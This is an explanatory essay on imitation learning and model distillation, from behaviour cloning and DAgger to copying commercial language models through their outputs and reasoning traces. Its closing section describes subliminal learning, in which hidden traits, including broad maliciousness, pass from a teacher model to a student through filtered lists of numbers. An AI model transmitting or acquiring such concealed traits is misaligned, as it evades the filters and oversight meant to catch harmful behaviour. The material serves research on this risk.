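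The charge is fair against anyone who says that a model cannot reason because it "just predicts the next token". That phrase describes how developers trained the model, not what the model computes to predict well. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the writer Scott Alexander calls this a confusion of levels, because a person predicts sensations at the same level where an AI predicts tokens. For example, the best predictor of the three-state source is entirely statistical, and it works by inferring a hidden state. Yudkowsky arguably makes the opposite mistake in his title. A reviewer of his essay complained that the title describes what GPTs *are*, namely predictors, while the argument concerns only their training task.

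Gilestro's evidence against the parrot view includes the Othello experiments and a chess model trained only on written moves, from which researchers could read both the positions of the pieces and an estimate of the players' skill. He also points out that the language model Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while he estimates its training text at 30 to 100 times that size. The model therefore can't be a lookup table like Block's for all of that text, though it can still have memorised particular passages, including the answers to some test questions.

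But some sceptics say what would count against them. Vafa and colleagues specified the score a coherent map would earn and found that their models fell well short. They also predicted a practical failure, which occurred when the models faced detours. Their version of the claim that a model has learned the look of good directions without learning the city is therefore testable, but it is also limited, since the model trained on wandering coped with detours far better. Vafa and colleagues compared their models with a perfect map, so Gilestro's condition about equal treatment raises the question of how experienced taxi drivers would score.

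Gilestro accepts that other objections remain open: a model trained only on text has no contact with the things words refer to, and high test scores may partly reflect skill at taking tests. He makes very few claims about base models, and his strongest claims are about complete systems with tools, memory and feedback. Whether a model's words refer to anything is a separate question from what it can do, as is whether it understands.

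### A good predictor need not work like its subject

In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even a model that predicts people very well need not resemble a person inside. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a particular bar will say. She doesn't get drunk herself. If she did, she would start to confuse one drunk with another, and her predictions would get worse.

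People sometimes predict others by imagining how they themselves would react in the same situation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works because human brains share the same basic structure, so each person can use their own brain as a model of someone else's. A neural network does not start training with this similarity, and it has to predict many different people.

The simpler experiments support the claim that a predictor can work differently from what it predicts. The three-state source generates random bits, while its best predictor generates none and tracks seven states of uncertainty about the source. The transformer that best predicted a planet's motion apparently fit ellipses to the planet's past positions, a computation the planet doesn't perform.

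These examples don't show how different a language model is from the people it predicts. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that the more a prediction reveals about its subject, the more closely the predictor's workings must correspond to the subject's. Another thought that networks might mostly learn to represent the same obvious things that brains do. This would fit Pope's view that brains and language models arrived at similar methods because few methods work well. The actress, too, is like the drunks in almost every way, except that she is sober. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a claim of likeness would need its own evidence, but their conclusion that what lies behind a language model's human manner "isn't very human-like at all" would need evidence too.

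The argument also applies most directly to base models, because further training can change which learned distinctions affect a model's output, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

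## Copying actions one step at a time

The orbit models became inaccurate when they had to build on their own predictions. A machine that copies someone's actions always has to build on its own output, because each action helps determine the situation that comes next.

Imitation learning means training a model to match a demonstrator's behaviour, with no reward for success at the task. The simplest version is behaviour cloning:

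1. Record the situations a demonstrator meets and the action they choose in each, such as the view from a car and the position of the steering wheel.
2. Train a model to predict the action from the situation.
3. Let the model act on its predictions.

Such a copy can stand in for a person who isn't available or a program that runs too slowly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that developers generally intend the copy to match the demonstrator, not outperform it.

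A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few views from the edge of the road. If a model trained on these recordings drifts to the edge, its own actions have caused a distribution shift. It then has to act in a situation it has hardly seen, and it will probably make another mistake.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts *T* steps, each bad step adds a loss of 1, and the clone chooses wrongly with probability *ε* in the situations the demonstrator meets. That probability applies until the clone's first mistake. After that, the clone may be in situations the demonstrator never met, where it could err on every remaining step.

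In the worst case, the clone never recovers, and every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1. The first mistake falls on step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t* − 1), and it spoils *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the expected cost as a sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2 \quad \text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small}$$

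With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, this comes to about 5. If the clone recovers immediately, each mistake affects only one step, and the expected number of affected steps is *εT*, or 0.1.

| Steps in the task | Expected cost if the clone never recovers | Expected cost if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

Ross and Bagnell's theorem also covers error rates that vary from step to step. If the average rate is *ε*, the chance of any mistake in a run is at most *εT*. A run with a mistake has a cost at most *T* above the demonstrator's, so the expected extra cost is at most *εT*². For the 100-step task, this bound is 10, about twice the sum above, because the bound is calculated as if every mistake came at the start.

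### Asking the demonstrator again

The recordings lack examples of what to do after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to collect them, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Train a clone on the demonstrations.
2. Let it act, and record the situations it gets into.
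3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new clone on everything collected so far, and repeat.

Like Angluin's algorithm for sealed boxes, DAgger collects answers for cases that a passive record might never include. Developers now train student language models on the students' own outputs for much the same reason.

DAgger's cost can grow linearly because each step handed from the demonstrator to the clone adds a limited amount. Suppose the clone acts for some number of steps and the demonstrator then takes over. Letting the clone act for one more step changes one action. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the demonstrator handles everything afterwards. The extra step then adds at most *u* times the chance that the clone gets it wrong. Moving from full demonstrator control to full clone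 control takes *T* such changes, so the total extra cost is at most *uεT*.

Here *ε* is the clone's error rate in situations it reaches itself, which is why DAgger trains on those. DAgger can't guarantee that *ε* is small, but after enough rounds it finds a clone that does nearly as well on the collected situations as the best available candidate. If a driver can steer back into the lane within a few steps, *u* is small however long the journey is. But *u* can be as large as *T* if one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, and then the bound again grows with the square of *T*.

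Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A controller trained only to copy a person's steering kept falling off the track, and more laps from that person didn't help because the laps were very similar. After 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of data, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off.

In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it never showed how to get free. With DAgger, the clone got stuck in early rounds, but the demonstrator then supplied the correct actions for those positions, and the clone learned to escape.

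### When plain cloning is enough

Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given and studied what happens as the task gets longer. But a longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that these extra steps can cancel the penalty for length.

The counting argument used for sealed boxes, with whole runs in place of single examples, gives a simplified version of their proof. Suppose the demonstrator's rule is one of *N* candidates, and the learner has *m* recorded runs. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every candidate that fits them all departs from the demonstrator, at any step, in at most a fraction (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*))/*m* of runs. If a run can earn a total reward of at most *R*, the expected loss is at most

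$$R\,\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound. Foster and colleagues proved a bound of the same form, with a larger constant, for cloning with the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then *R* = *T* and the loss of reward grows linearly with the number of steps. In the earlier example, doubling the task to 200 steps would also halve the error rate per step, so the expected loss of reward would rise from 4.9 to 9.7 instead of 18.8.

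This result needs several assumptions:

- One of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly. If none does, the remaining error per step can again multiply with the length of the task.
- The set of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the task. This is reasonable if the learner uses one rule throughout, as a transformer does. If every step needs its own rule, ln *N* grows with *T* and the quadratic cost returns. DAgger can then do better, provided that mistakes are recoverable.
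- The demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. With a demonstrator who sometimes varies, the guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

Under these assumptions, no method that queries the demonstrator can improve on linear growth for every problem. Rajaraman and colleagues had already found that querying doesn't help in the worst case when each step may need its own rule and mistakes can be permanent. They also noticed that cloning needs only one demonstrated run to match the demonstrator perfectly on the example Ross and Bagnell had used to illustrate quadratic growth.

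Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. They cloned a program that makes a simulated figure walk and another that plays the Atari game Beamrider, and scaled the rewards so that a longer run was not worth more. The clones' losses did not grow with run length. Losses did grow in a task where the model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences require a more complex rule.

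### Why continuous control is harder

A clone can match its demonstrator's chess move exactly, but almost never its steering angle. If only exact matches count as correct, nearly every continuous action is a mistake, and a bound based on the chance of any mistake is uninformative. The clone's performance depends instead on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away both when nobody controls it and when the demonstrator does.

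Their proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, that look identical in the recordings. Neither demonstrator ever strays in a certain direction, so the recordings don't show how to correct a deviation that way. A small error by the clone creates one. Suppose the clone responds to a deviation *x* with the action *ax*. With one choice of the proof's constants, every step multiplies the deviation by

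$$|1.5 + a| \;\text{ in the first system, and by }\; |a - 0.875| \;\text{ in the second}$$

The first demonstrator would use *a* = −1.5 and the second *a* = 0.875, and each would remove the deviation in its own system in one step. Without information about which system it is in, a clone's best worst-case value is *a* = −0.3125, which multiplies the deviation by about 1.19 per step in both systems. At that rate, an error of 0.001 grows to more than 5 in 50 steps. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but then the clone would not be copying the actions that the recordings do show.

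The two theoretical results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner can match whole runs exactly with high probability. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the learner can only match them approximately, that it doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, and that the demonstrations cover a narrow range of situations. They also assume that the clone's action varies smoothly with the current state, apart from any random noise, which must have the same distribution in every state.

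Relaxing these assumptions can remove the exponential growth. Some robots commit to several actions at a time, a method called action chunking. On a simulated version of the difficult system, ordinary cloning got worse at the task during training even as its predictions improved, but chunks of four or eight actions avoided the exponential growth. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help, because they show how the demonstrator corrects deviations. But if the uncontrolled system is unstable, then on some problems no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth.

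These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions, and its clone did no worse on longer runs. The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues shows that a small prediction error doesn't guarantee good control, but not that most robots will behave like their difficult system.

### Copying a symptom

A clone can also predict the demonstrator's actions well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Suppose a developer trains one model on images that include the dashboard and another on the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. Because the light comes on only after the car starts braking, it is off when a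 pedestrian steps out, and the model doesn't brake.

In the recordings, this rule is wrong only at the moments when the driver starts or stops braking. Recording more journeys adds more of these moments, but they remain the same small share of the data, so the rule's average error stays low. The Connect 4 model that ignored the board was nearly always right for the same reason. But once the clone is driving, the light depends on the clone's own actions and no longer carries any information about the road.

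A model that can see the recent past can take a similar shortcut by repeating the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. If a driver changes actions at only one step in 100, a model that always repeats the last action is right 99% of the time, but a car it controls will never start moving from a stop.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input in several simulated tasks, including the video game Pong. In Pong the extra information made the clone better at predicting the demonstrator and worse at playing. Across the tasks, clones with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed completely, so more data can sometimes overcome the shortcut. They also cite an earlier experiment by other researchers, who trained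 models to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past path as an input:

| Input | Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The model that better predicted unseen demonstrations drove worse on every measure, so a developer who used that test to choose between the models would have picked the wrong one.

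Someone has to break the correlation to find out what the demonstrator responds to. Switching the brake light on and watching the driver would show that the light doesn't make them brake. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs. They then found the right subset either by asking the expert about situations where versions using different subsets disagreed, or by letting those versions act and comparing their rewards. DAgger can also help, because when the clone fails to brake and the light is off, the expert will still label the situation "brake".

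### What the demonstrator knew

The demonstrator may also act on information that the learner doesn't receive. For example, the planning program that demonstrated how to play Super Mario Bros. had full access to the game's internal state, while the learner had only features of the image.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain how this can mislead sequence models, which include language models. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The recordings used to train the model show which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

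When the model plays by itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it chooses at random with the expert's frequencies and picks box 1. It then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize there, because in the recordings the prize was always in the box the expert chose. The true probability is 1/2. More recordings would reinforce the mistake, since they would all show experts finding prizes.

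The model has taken its own action as evidence about the world. In symbols, let *θ* be what the expert knew, *a* the action and *o* what the model observes afterwards. The model's belief after someone else's action should be the first of these, and its belief after its own action should be the second:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

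The notation do(*a*) marks an intervention, an action that the model chose without access to *θ*. The second formula leaves out *P*(*a* | *θ*) because such a choice reveals nothing about *θ*. The model can still learn about *θ* from the results of its actions.

The error can also compound. Suppose the expert chooses the right box 90% of the time, and each choice is followed by a hint that is right 60% of the time. The model chooses box 1, and the hint points to box 2. If the model treats its own choice as an expert's, it calculates odds of 9/1 × 4/6, or 6 to 1, in favour of box 1. The correct odds are 2 to 3, so box 2 is more likely. The model will probably choose box 1 again, which multiplies its calculated odds by another 9.

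A language model can make this mistake with its own sentences. If it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it may then treat the guess as evidence about the menu. Inferring hidden facts from text makes next-token prediction powerful, but the inference is unsound when the model wrote the text without access to those facts.

Ortega and colleagues propose making the model treat its own actions as interventions, which requires knowing what causes what. They show that a model can learn to do this if its training includes counterfactual error signals as well as the expert's recorded actions. The problem also disappears when the observations reveal what the expert knew.

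*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) connects this problem to the brake light. A hazard makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light, so a model that misses the hazard can learn to treat the light as the cause of braking. But hiding the dashboard works only if the hazard is visible in the rest of the image. If the driver braked because of a warning on the radio, the model can't learn the right rule from images alone.

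### Robots that practise

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported results from a robot model that learns first from demonstrations and then from its own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. They began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, and continued as follows:

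1. They trained a second model to estimate, from the images and the instruction, how many steps remained before the task succeeded.
2. They used these estimates to label each recorded action as positive or negative, depending on how much it had advanced the task.
3. They trained the robot model on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. It could then learn from poor actions without repeating them, because in use the robot asks for a positive action.
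4. They fine-tuned the robot model on demonstrations of one task, let the robot attempt that task, and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, a person took over to correct mistakes, as in a form of DAgger. They then retrained both models with the new data.

After learning from its own attempts, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when folding varied laundry and making espresso, and it failed roughly half as often. It made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Amin and colleagues compared this robot with a version that had already used the positive and negative labels in its early training and was then fine-tuned on demonstrations. That version did better than ordinary imitation, so the gain over imitation alone was probably larger.

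The robot didn't always need human corrections to improve. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier version often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

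Corrections were also less useful than DAgger's theory assumes. Amin and colleagues found that a person taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed. They used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and relied on the robot's own attempts for the rest. People still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and set up the next one.

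Such training does not automatically remove the shortcuts a robot picks up from demonstrations. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". It cites general-purpose robot models that link their movements to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. So far, each kind of shortcut has needed either its own fix or help from an expert, which is expensive, and nobody has shown that a fix for one kind works on another. Practice can expose a shortcut that makes the robot fail, but a robot that practises a single task in front of a fixed camera can ignore its instructions and still succeed every time.

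## Copying a stronger language model

People make awkward demonstrators. They get tired, they correct a robot inconsistently, and they can't say how close they came to choosing a different action. A language model is far more convenient, because it will answer whatever a developer sends it, as often as the developer likes. When developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, they call it distillation. The usual procedure is short:

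1. Collect a large set of prompts, such as maths problems or requests for code.
2. Run the teacher on them and save what it writes.
3. Throw out the bad outputs. For a maths problem, a program can check the final answer.
4. Train the student to give high probability to the saved outputs, one token at a time, just as in next-token training.

AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, which are cheaper to run. Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) as transferring capability with "minimal performance loss". This is true of some distilled models, but others perform much worse than the models they were distilled from.

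### Answers, probabilities and traces

A student that sees only the teacher's text has a loss of −log₂ *q*(*x* | *h*) on each saved token *x*, where *q* is the student's probability and *h* is the text so far. If the developer can also read the probability *p* that the teacher gave to every possible next token, the student can train on all of them at once:

$$L = -\sum_x p(x \mid h)\,\log_2 q(x \mid h)$$

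This loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The first loss is equivalent when averaged over enough samples from the teacher, so a developer could eventually learn the probabilities from answers alone, but this can take many samples. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 1%, for example, estimating that probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 samples from the same point in the same text.

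Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean showed how much information these probabilities can contain in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015). Their large network misclassified 67 of 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A smaller network trained on the correct labels misclassified 146, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6% of them after they adjusted its parameters to make it more likely to answer "3". They chose the adjustment using the test images, which slightly inflates the last result. The smaller network could learn what a 3 looks like from images of other digits because the large network's probabilities showed which of those images looked slightly like a 3.

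Outsiders who copy a commercial model rarely get its full probabilities. They get final answers and sometimes a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Like the written-out carries in addition, a trace helps by replacing one prediction that takes many steps of work with many predictions that each take little. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google quickly stopped showing users Gemini's traces, probably because it feared distillation.

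### Copying a translator

A model's answers can be enough to copy its ability at a narrow task. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) trained new models on translations collected from other systems. They measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation.

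The researchers first copied translation systems they had built themselves. A copy could use a different type of network from the original, or train on parliamentary proceedings when the original had trained on TED talks, and still score within a point of it. The overlap between the copies' translations and the original's reached 70.5 BLEU, compared with only 62.1 for two models trained on the same human translations from different random starting weights. So the copies had reproduced the original's particular choices as well as its skill. Some learned faster than the original, probably because machine translations are simpler and more regular than human ones.

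The researchers then copied three commercial systems for English to German, using about 4.5 million sentences of queries for each.

| System | News, original | News, copy | TED talks, original | TED talks, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

The copies had been trained on sentences like those in the first test, and switching to talks hurt their performance only slightly. In Nepali-to-English translation, the copy of Google's system scored 22.0 and Google's own system scored 22.1, while the best public system at the time scored 15.1.

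The copies also shared some of the originals' mistakes. Wallace and his colleagues searched for small changes to a sentence that made a copy mistranslate it, then tried the altered sentences on the commercial systems, which mistranslated several of them in the same way. For example, changing 100°F to 102°F in a cry for help made Google's system turn the temperature into 22°C. A model that had only learned to translate well would not be expected to fail on the same sentences as Google's.

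Copying a stronger model suits translation because a few million ordinary sentences cover most of what users send a translation system. A general assistant has no typical input that a dataset could cover in the same way.

### ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

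About 70 crowd workers then compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the broad copies did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations to the training data didn't improve their scores.

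The raters had been judging surface features. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original 13-billion-parameter base model also did so 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself does so only 83% of the time, so the copy had almost no room to improve on this measure. Its tone had become just as authoritative. Asked to compare two algorithms for reinforcement learning, it gave an overview, a tidy list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong throughout. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject would have to look things up to notice the errors. GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a judge, made much the same mistake as the raters.

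Narrow imitation worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, then trained other copies on only those.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | Natural Questions score, 7 billion parameters | Natural Questions score, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
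| Short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow training closed nearly two-thirds of the gap for the larger model. The 6,000 short answers used in that training can't contain many of the facts in a test of new questions, so the student probably already had most of those facts from its pre-training and learned to produce them briefly when asked. Gudibande and colleagues similarly describe fine-tuning in general as a light method for getting a model to extract its knowledge. On that view, the capability was latent before the training, and broad imitation failed because the base models lacked most of ChatGPT's knowledge.

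Larger base models did improve steadily on the benchmarks. The researchers concluded that anyone hoping to match ChatGPT should work on better base models, because conversations amounting to a thousandth of the pre-training data could never make up for a weaker one. But they added that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's behaviour. Open base models soon got much better, which made the second point more important than the first.

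### Learning from written reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that wrote long reasoning traces. DeepSeek had trained it largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The company also used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples, about 600,000 of them with reasoning, and trained smaller open models on these without reinforcement learning.

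For comparison, DeepSeek also trained one of these base models, a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba, directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The scores below are percentages on a maths competition (AIME), a broader set of maths problems, graduate-level science questions and programming tasks.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
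| 32B base model, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| The same base model, R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Imitation easily outperformed reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model finds in its own attempts, and a small model rarely finds good solutions to hard problems. R1, a much larger model, had already done that search, and its traces recorded the results. However, the comparison leaves out the computation that R1's search required. DeepSeek wrote that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

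Two other groups soon showed how few traces a student may need. In "s1: Simple test-time scaling" (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 problems for their difficulty, variety and quality, and collected traces for them from one of Google's Gemini models. The student, a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that could already follow instructions, solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 afterwards. It solved 16 when trained on all 59,000 problems in the original pool, and 11 when trained on 1,000 chosen at random. Thirty problems make for a noisy test, but the 1,000 selected examples clearly gave most of the improvement that the full pool did.

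In "LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning" (2025), Yixin Ye and colleagues reported 57% on the same competition after training a model on 817 worked solutions. An older Alibaba model of the same size, which had seen less mathematics in pre-training, reached only about 10% after training on the same solutions. Eight hundred solutions can't teach a model algebra, but they can show one that already knows algebra how to use it over several pages, by trying an approach, checking the result and going back if it fails.

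An experiment by Dacheng Li and colleagues, also from 2025, supports this reading. They altered the traces before training a student on them. Using traces that ended in wrong answers reduced the student's accuracy by only 3.2%, while shuffling or deleting steps reduced it much more. The student apparently learned how one step leads to the next and relied on its own knowledge of mathematics for the rest. So the teacher in a sense passed on form, as ChatGPT had with its lists, but this form helps solve problems.

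Student models also seem to learn more from exact reasoning traces than from summaries of them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) has a section on protecting exact traces. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the finding behind it, which is that students that learned coding and defensive security from exact traces outperformed students that learned from high-level summaries, even after both had light reinforcement learning. OpenAI has a commercial reason to hide its traces, but the result is unsurprising, since a summary leaves out the small steps that make each prediction easy.

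### Teachers that are too strong

Training on a stronger model's outputs doesn't always produce a better student model. In "Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners" (2025), Yuetai Li and colleagues found that models of about 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned more from short reasoning traces than from long ones, and more from a middling teacher than from a very strong one. Mixing short and long traces worked better than using either alone. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the mixture added more than 8 points on two maths tests compared with long traces alone.

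Why this happens isn't settled, but a strong teacher's trace often covers in one step what a small model needs several steps to work out. The student can learn to write that step without being able to do the reasoning behind it, and it then learns to continue a text it doesn't understand. In use, the student must continue from its own text instead of the teacher's, so its errors can compound, as they do in a driving system trained by imitation.

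The remedy resembles DAgger. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt at a problem, and the teacher then reads it and gives, for every position, the probabilities it would have assigned to the next token. The student adjusts its probabilities *q* towards the teacher's *p* on text that the student itself has produced:

$$\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q} \sum_t D\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

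Here *x* is the student's attempt and *x*₍<*t*₎ is the part before position *t*. The student gets a correction for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it might get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

Alibaba's Qwen3 Technical Report (2025) compares the methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. After ordinary distillation from saved outputs, the model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Starting from that model, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of the computing time that reinforcement learning used.

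Someone copying a rival's model can't use the method in this form, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft found a partial substitute: they trained another model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student when its answers passed for the teacher's. This can work with only the teacher's final text, but it rewards resemblance, and as with the ChatGPT copies, an answer can resemble a good one in every respect a judge notices without being good.

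### What a student of traces may lose

R1 writes more on harder problems, much as people take longer over them. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, asked whether the six models DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, do the same. (The first Chinese phrase in the title refers to someone who tried to copy how people walked in the city of Handan, failed, and forgot how to walk.) The team gave the models arithmetic, syllogisms and other reasoning problems for which earlier researchers had recorded people's response times, then correlated the logarithm of the number of tokens a model wrote with the logarithm of the time people took.

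The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its students, and 0.53 for comparable models that had not trained on R1's traces. Imitation therefore seemed to have made the students less sensitive to difficulty than they could have been without it. Hu and colleagues propose that students multiply the length of their answers by a fixed factor, about 2.44, however hard the problem is.

That last claim can't be true of every problem. If a student wrote 2.44 times as much on each one, the logarithm of its length would always rise by the same constant, which wouldn't change the correlation from 0.53. The factor may describe averages, but the length of individual answers must also have become more erratic. Part of that could be because the researchers always took the most probable next token. DeepSeek advises against doing this with R1 and its students because they can fall into endless repetition,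 which would add length unrelated to difficulty.

The students averaged 90.0% accuracy on the problems, against 85.7% for the models without R1's traces. Accuracy rose from 83.9% to 96.4% on syllogisms and from 78.7% to 87.2% on problems about relations between objects, but only from 64.8% to 67.1% on everyday judgements about causes. R1's training examples leaned heavily towards mathematics, code and logic, so the students improved most on the tests most similar to those examples.

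Hu and colleagues conclude that a human-like pattern of effort comes from "active reinforcement, not passive imitation". Their comparison can't establish this, because the only model in it that had learned long reasoning through reinforcement was also about ten times the size of the largest student. A fair test would train the same model both ways. Maggie Huan and colleagues did this in "Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?" (2025), but they measured accuracy on other tasks, not effort. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, once by imitating a stronger model's solutions and once by reinforcement learning. Both versions got better at mathematics. The improvement from reinforcement learning largely carried over to other kinds of task, while the version trained by imitation often got worse outside mathematics. The researchers found the same tendency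 when they surveyed more than 20 published reasoning models.

This fits how the two methods work. Imitation trains a student to match the teacher's wording at every token, including tokens that don't affect the answer, and this alters parameters that other abilities depend on. Reinforcement learning starts from text the model already tends to write and makes some of it more likely, so it changes those parameters less. This difference also explains why imitation worked better in DeepSeek's test of mathematics, science and code, where the student needed to produce something it would rarely have written on its own.

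### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Students can also learn traits from a teacher's output that no reader could detect in it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained another copy of the original model on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect.

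Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. In another test, the teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure computer code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's number lists. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, while students of normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

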